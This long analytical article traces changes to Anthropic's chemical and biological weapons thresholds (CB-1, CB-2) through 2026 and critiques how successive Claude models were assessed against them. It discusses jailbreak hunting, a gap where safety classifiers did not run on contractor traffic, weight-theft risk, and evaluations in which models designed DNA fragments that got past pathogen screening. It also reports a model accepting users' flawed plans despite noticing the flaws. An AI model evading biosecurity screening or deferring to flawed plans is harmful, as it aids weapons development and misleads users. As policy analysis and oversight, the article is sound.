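For the novel threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole have security that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to get past, probably at about SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan falls well short of this, promising only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose Security Standard was never meant to stop a state that targets the company. Anthropic could therefore follow its plan and still release a model that helps a state towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while guarding the weights with security that might not keep that state out. It would have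 to explain in a Risk Report why it thought the benefits justified the risk.

Version 3.0 replaces a stricter commitment, whose requirements were unclear, with one that Anthropic can meet. It drops the rule that a model without adequate safeguards must not be released.

It isn't entirely clear how binding the plans are. Anthropic describes them in a footnote as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, including in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are "not hard commitments". The firmest obligation is probably that Anthropic must keep its safeguards in line with what it describes in its Risk Reports, or track and report the differences.

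Version 3.0's promises to delay development or release apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", which it currently defines by their ability to speed up AI research. Crossing a weapons threshold does not trigger these promises. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Version 3.0 also drops version 2.2's rule that a threshold be treated as crossed when doubt remained. Anthropic must now discuss "whether we believe we've crossed" each threshold. It still treats doubt about the lower threshold as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, but doubt about the higher one has no automatic consequence.

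### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on with weaker protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

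In the announcement, Anthropic gave three more reasons:

- Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Biology was its example.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND considered its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible".

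Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for this, since a weak ASL-4 standard would have drawn less attention than openly backing away from its earlier commitments.

Some of the reasons support the changes better than others. Ambiguity in pre-set thresholds would be a reason to make them more precise or to drop them, but Anthropic kept two thresholds, still worded with "significantly", and deleted the conditions that had made the lower one easier to test. The RAND example concerns SL5, but the recommended level for a model that could help develop novel weapons is SL4, so the example doesn't show that adequate security for that model is unachievable.

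The argument about other developers is stronger, but it depends on how far behind they are. One company's pause achieves little if rival models already give a weapons team the same help. But if only Anthropic's model can provide that help, holding that model back removes the danger for as long as the lead lasts. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for highly capable models, where it promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. It does not explain why the promise doesn't cover a model that is ahead only in biology.

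Anthropic also conceded that one company's view of a good safety argument "may be very different from another's", and hoped that third parties would eventually judge such arguments. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted, and the first report did not need it. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR did not review the weapons sections, where Anthropic was less certain.

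### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic concluded in the Risk Report that its models with ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the non-novel threshold, and that none of its models met the novel one. It rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Novel weapons got the higher risk rating even though no model had met that threshold, because the ratings take safeguards into account and Anthropic had not yet extended its classifiers to novel weapons.

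**Known weapons.** Anthropic reused Opus 4's acquisition trial result for Opus 4.6 instead of repeating the trial, which it now reserves for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. Any model about as capable as Opus 4 gets ASL-3 safeguards without the trial. This saves money and errs on the side of caution, but nobody has published how much more a newer model would help a novice plan. The automated scores did rise. Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions with images, and beat the human baseline on all four sets of laboratory questions.

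The case for low risk therefore depended on the safeguards. Anthropic had found no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. More than 100 people a month were looking for jailbreaks through its bug bounty programme, for rewards of up to $45,000. But the jailbreaks they found took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. It had also put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards, because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

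Some users could work without the classifiers. Anthropic listed up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company, US government users on classified networks, and a few hundred others.

The published list omitted a much larger group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the company's later disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. That is roughly 2,700 each on average, far more than the dozens of questions Anthropic thought a novice would need. This doesn't mean anyone misused the access, but it weakens the February case, which relied on the assumption that few people outside government could get round the classifiers without a jailbreak.

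For novel weapons, the case depended on Opus 4.6's limited abilities, and the evidence for those limits came mostly from the expert trials and red teaming described in its system card. The automated tests were not very reassuring, because the model exceeded the upper limit on three of the six computational biology tasks and scored 0.615 on a test of difficult biological data analysis, against 0.573 for humans. Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from the training data, but thought a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning the model.

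Anthropic also argued that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced group to try to develop such a weapon, succeed, and then release it. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help from a model would matter most, so it could not be sure that its tests measured the right things.

The report also casts some doubt on the plan for the novel threshold. Anthropic worried that blocking every relevant use would seriously hold back beneficial life sciences research, and it did not know whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that harm. The plan commits Anthropic to covering only "the most likely vectors", which allows a compromise, but the company had not decided what the wider protections would cover.

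### CB-1, CB-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not give the thresholds short names in version 3.0 or 3.1. In the February Risk Report, it headed the relevant sections "CB weapons threat model 1" and "CB weapons threat model 2". The labels CB-1, for the non-novel threshold, and CB-2, for the novel one, seem to have first appeared in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike the numbers in CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, the numbers in these labels do not correspond to ASLs.

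Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not make it generally available. These were the main results for weapons:

| Test | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Over a dozen experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | For CB-1, a median of 2; for CB-2, a rating of 4 from a third of the experts | Median of 2, no ratings of 4 |
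| PhD biologists write a protocol for recovering a known virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Ten PhD biologists plan a catastrophic biological agent | One credible plan that owes a lot to the model | None |
| The model analyses and designs RNA sequences | Better than 75 per cent of human participants; better than the best one | Passed the first mark, not the second |

For CB-1, the experts' median rating reached the level Anthropic had set as a meaningful signal. The company still found it hard to be confident either way, but it didn't have to decide, because it was applying safeguards it considered at least as strong as ASL-3. It again rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

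Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, mainly because it was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. Experts found that it tended to choose complicated approaches over simple ones and did not challenge flawed assumptions. This evidence fits the conclusion, but Anthropic acknowledged that much of it is a matter of judgment.

The virology result would have been a warning sign for CBRN-4 under the limit of 4.5 critical failures that Anthropic used in November 2025. The company had since lowered that limit and reclassified the trial, listing its results as evidence about novel weapons in February and about known weapons in April. The reclassification makes sense because the virus in the trial is known and its protocol is published, but it meant that the result no longer counted towards the higher threshold.

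Anthropic also had two specialists in chemical weapons defence test the model. It had said in several earlier system cards that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own for the policy. The specialists' findings resembled those of the biologists, but two people are a small sample for half of what the thresholds cover.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed later in April and was generally available. Anthropic described it as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarized the biological case similarly, saying that the company had been comfortable with Mythos and this model was weaker. The inference is reasonable for CB-2, because Anthropic had said that its conclusion about Mythos Preview would hold even if it released that model to everyone. It is less convincing for chemistry, where Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4.7 was relatively strong, although nobody seemed very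 worried.

A June post on LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, objected that many real decisions arise before a model has clearly crossed either threshold. It proposed keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes. One such level might go at 3 on the scale used to rate Mythos Preview. Two biology experts gave the model that rating, meaning that its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and Anthropic had attached no consequence to it.

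### What counts as significant help for an expert?

While assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic recognised that "under a very literal reading" of the novel threshold, this model and many others already gave significant help to the relevant attackers, simply by making them more productive. It had meant much greater help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and used that interpretation when it concluded that the model was below CB-2.

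Anthropic applied this interpretation by testing whether the model could match a top research team or specialised laboratory. The company noted that this test resembled the old working definition of CBRN-4, which concerned raising entry-level PhD biologists to the level of a world-class state team. The old definition therefore still guided the tests after Anthropic deleted it from the policy.

The interpretation is sensible, since a threshold that any good research assistant crosses would be useless. But the literal reading is also plausible. Both thresholds use the words "significantly help", yet Anthropic required very different ratings for them. A typical rating of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, was a meaningful signal for CB-1, while only a 4 counted for CB-2. If saving experts time were enough for both, Mythos Preview would have shown signs of crossing CB-2,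 and Anthropic's plan would have called for wider protections.

Anthropic itself disclosed the problem, but applied the narrower meaning before changing the text. It wrote that it would probably revise the policy to match its intentions, and did so the following month.

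## May 2026 to now: the rewritten threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that many of its models already met the threshold for novel weapons on a literal reading, because they made weapons experts more productive. It reworded the threshold, also called CB-2, in Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. A model now reaches it only if it can stand in for experts who are very hard to recruit. Version 3.4, the current version, followed on 8 July. Its five changes concern automated research and the handling of Risk Reports and left both weapons thresholds unchanged. CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, has had the same wording since February.

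### What the model has to replace

Anthropic's threshold now describes a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could carry out every step, from designing the agent to releasing it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

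Four footnotes explain the terms, three of them only by example:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic is thinking of teams that a real attacker could assemble.
- A "small number" of specialists might mean hundreds.
- The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.
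- The comparison is with a world that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

The number of specialists matters because a weapons programme needs one who will help. If one specialist in a thousand could be bribed, threatened or persuaded, a field of 5,000 would almost certainly include at least one such person, but a field of 300 would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. A model that can do the specialist's work removes this obstacle for every team that gets access to it.

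### Which way each change pushes

| Part | February 2026 | Since May 2026 | Reaching the threshold is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist | Harder |
| Help with what | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Designing a new agent, and the rest of the work through to its release | Harder |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
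| Who gets the help | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Unclear |

The new standard for help makes the most difference, particularly when a model can replace some specialists but not others. Suppose a weapon requires four kinds of scarce specialist, and a team has a 1 in 4 chance of recruiting each, so its chance of getting all four is 1 in 256. A model that replaces three of them raises the chance to 1 in 4, a 64-fold increase. But the team still can't finish without recruiting the fourth, so on a strict reading the model has not crossed the threshold.

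A model could halve the development time of a state programme that already employs the right specialists, and still stay below the threshold if it replaced none of them. CBRN-4 covered that kind of acceleration until February. The new wording also excludes help with obtaining an existing agent, however deadly, because it covers only novel development.

The change in the required level of harm, by contrast, makes the threshold easier to cross. A model that could replace the missing specialist for a new pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19, but not for anything worse, would cross it now and would not have before. The change matters little for chemical weapons, because a chemical attack with consequences on that scale is hard to imagine.

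The new description of the team has opposing effects on how much a model can add. More money lets the team do more without the model, but recent graduates know less than the "experts" in the old example, so the model can help them more.

CBRN-3's baseline was the online resources of 2023 without language models. The new baseline also allows the AI models of that year, which makes the threshold slightly harder to reach. This should make little practical difference, because those models probably couldn't do much of a world-leading specialist's work. Version 3.0 had no baseline, and adding one with a fixed date prevents comparisons with the latest rival models.

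Overall, the rewritten threshold is almost certainly harder for current models to reach than the old one. Anthropic judges that they are below it because they cannot replace the specialists, and the threshold's lower level of harm makes no difference until a model can.

### Revision or clarification?

According to its changelog, Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

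Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and described the change as another weakening of the policy. He considered it a "revision" rather than a "clarification". He also objected that Anthropic was now assuming that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters and that making a novel pathogen requires it.

Mowshowitz is largely right about the text, though "strictly" goes too far because the required harm is lower. In Anthropic's favour, it published its narrower interpretation in April, before it had a model that made the difference important. But the wording the board approved in February set a lower threshold.

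### Claude Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new wording. The company ran only automated tests, without red teaming or trials with people, because it considered the model no more capable in chemistry and biology than Mythos Preview. As in April, it concluded that the model would give limited help to groups that could not already develop novel weapons but might speed up groups that could.

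Opus 4.8 did outscore Mythos Preview on two tests. It designed DNA fragments that got past screening for 7 of 10 pathogens, while Mythos Preview managed none, though Anthropic thought its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was also slightly better at ranking RNA sequences by how well they would work (0.786 against 0.768, where 1 is a perfect ranking). In response, Anthropic introduced a measure that covers only the top sequences, the ones a designer would develop. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, about the same as guessing, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

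The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questioned the decision to skip new human tests. It argued that skipping them was justified only if Opus 4.8 was at most as capable as Mythos Preview in every relevant respect, and that the threshold had just changed. The first objection is fair, though Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.8 on seven of nine general life sciences tests. The second is weaker, because Anthropic's April tests had already measured whether the model could match top experts. But none of those tests had directly compared specialists with generalists who had the model's help. Anthropic published a test of that kind twelve days later.

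### Claude Mythos 5 and the border of CB-2

On 9 June, Anthropic released its most capable model yet in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights with additional filters and is open to everyone. Anthropic concluded that the model was close to the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

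The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in defensive biology. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, used the model to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. They had 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in the exercise. The other three were general microbiologists.

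Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5, which implies that AI made the teams about 36 times as fast.

This is close to what the new threshold describes, since the generalists did not seem to need a specialist. But there were only three teams of each kind. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two best teams would both be generalists one time in five, so the result is roughly what one would expect if the model had cancelled the specialists' advantage. It could also easily have happened by luck if the specialists still had a moderate advantage. Nobody tested the teams' plans, and the figure of 72.5 days is the graders' guess, because no team worked without the model.

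The weapons trials gave less clear results. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Expert red teamers rated the model's help with chemistry at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating for biology.

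The automated tests for known weapons no longer distinguished the models well:

| Test | Score Anthropic considers notable | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step virology, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Multi-step virology, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
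| Pathogens for which a design got past DNA screening | All 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Mythos 5 was the strongest model overall but did not lead on any of these tests. On the first virology task, it lost marks partly because its answers were shorter and left out small steps listed in the marking scheme. The tests for novel weapons were more informative. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at predicting how RNA sequences behave. In another test, on harmless viruses, misleading training data made earlier models do worse but had little effect on Mythos 5. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

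### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered truly new. It also had poor strategic judgment, often accepting a user's flawed plan even when it had noticed the flaws. Anthropic added that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that the company could not check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

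These limitations make the model less able to replace a leading specialist, whose value lies partly in knowing which ideas to drop. But the team described in the threshold includes people with PhDs, who could supply some of that judgment. Anthropic also expected better prompting and software to fix some of the other weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations and forgetting constraints in long sessions. A team that spent months working with the model would probably get better results from it than the testers did.

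Two weeks after Anthropic rewrote the threshold, the new wording probably also determined whether Mythos 5 met it. Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel biological weapon. That matches the February wording, "significantly help threat actors", so Mythos 5 seems to meet the old threshold, provided that the weapons in question could do far more damage than COVID-19.

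Anthropic also thought that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas". Such partial substitution can greatly raise a team's chances of success even if the model stays below the threshold. Under version 2.2, being this close to the threshold would have been enough for Anthropic to treat the model as having crossed it.

### The filters on Fable 5

Anthropic added protections before a model crossed the threshold. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers for biology and chemistry, on top of the ASL-3 ones. When the new classifiers detect a restricted subject, Anthropic's apps pass the question to the latest Opus model and tell the user. Developers who use Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

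Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities for specific beneficial work, and it later refined the filters.

Anthropic justified the filters partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a model could accelerate. This is a good reason to block such questions, but the rewritten threshold does not count acceleration. The June post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* pointed out that Anthropic had added protections against novel weapons even though it judged the model to be below that threshold.

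Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security to protect the weights from theft. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe states were prioritizing this. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any earlier model.

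### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

The rating for novel weapons had therefore not changed since February, although the models had become much more capable. The new filters are the most likely reason. The rating for known weapons had risen from "very low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called this increase a quiet retroactive change and linked it to the eleven months when the classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic. Anthropic had already used the higher rating in the Mythos 5 card in June.

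Anthropic had fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Such gaps matter more for CB-1 than for CB-2, because the argument that known weapons pose low risk depends on the filters.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about considering only that scenario. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

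The Risk Report also covered an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had no current plans to release the model externally. Anthropic must include an unreleased model if it significantly raises the risks from misalignment or automated research, but not if it raises only the risk from weapons. Anthropic could therefore have an internal model over CB-2 without the policy requiring it to publish anything about that model's weapons risk. This omission is odd because a state could also steal the weights of an unreleased model.

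### The models after Mythos 5

In July, Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and considered it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, its mid-sized model, as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

Anthropic was more direct about Claude Mythos 5.1, judging in the card's summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had usually written that it was "treating" a model as over CB-1, or that its results were consistent with that. In May 2025, it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 only because it could not rule out that the model could give such help. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological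 safeguards as Fable 5.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for that decision. It found that most of the case depended on the model's failures in red teaming, where it did not show strategic judgment, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since the Opus 4.8 card in May.

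Relying on human red teamers is reasonable, since no automated test can yet show whether a model could replace a leading specialist. But red teaming is slow, involves few people and depends on their opinions, so it may miss a small improvement from one model to the next. The model weaknesses it finds can also disappear with a new model or a better way of using the current one.

A finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would change less now than when Anthropic wrote version 3.0, because the company has already extended its protections to more uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The larger effect would be on security, because Anthropic would have to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met the SL4 standard it recommends to the industry. It has already acknowledged that a determined state might get hold of Mythos 5.
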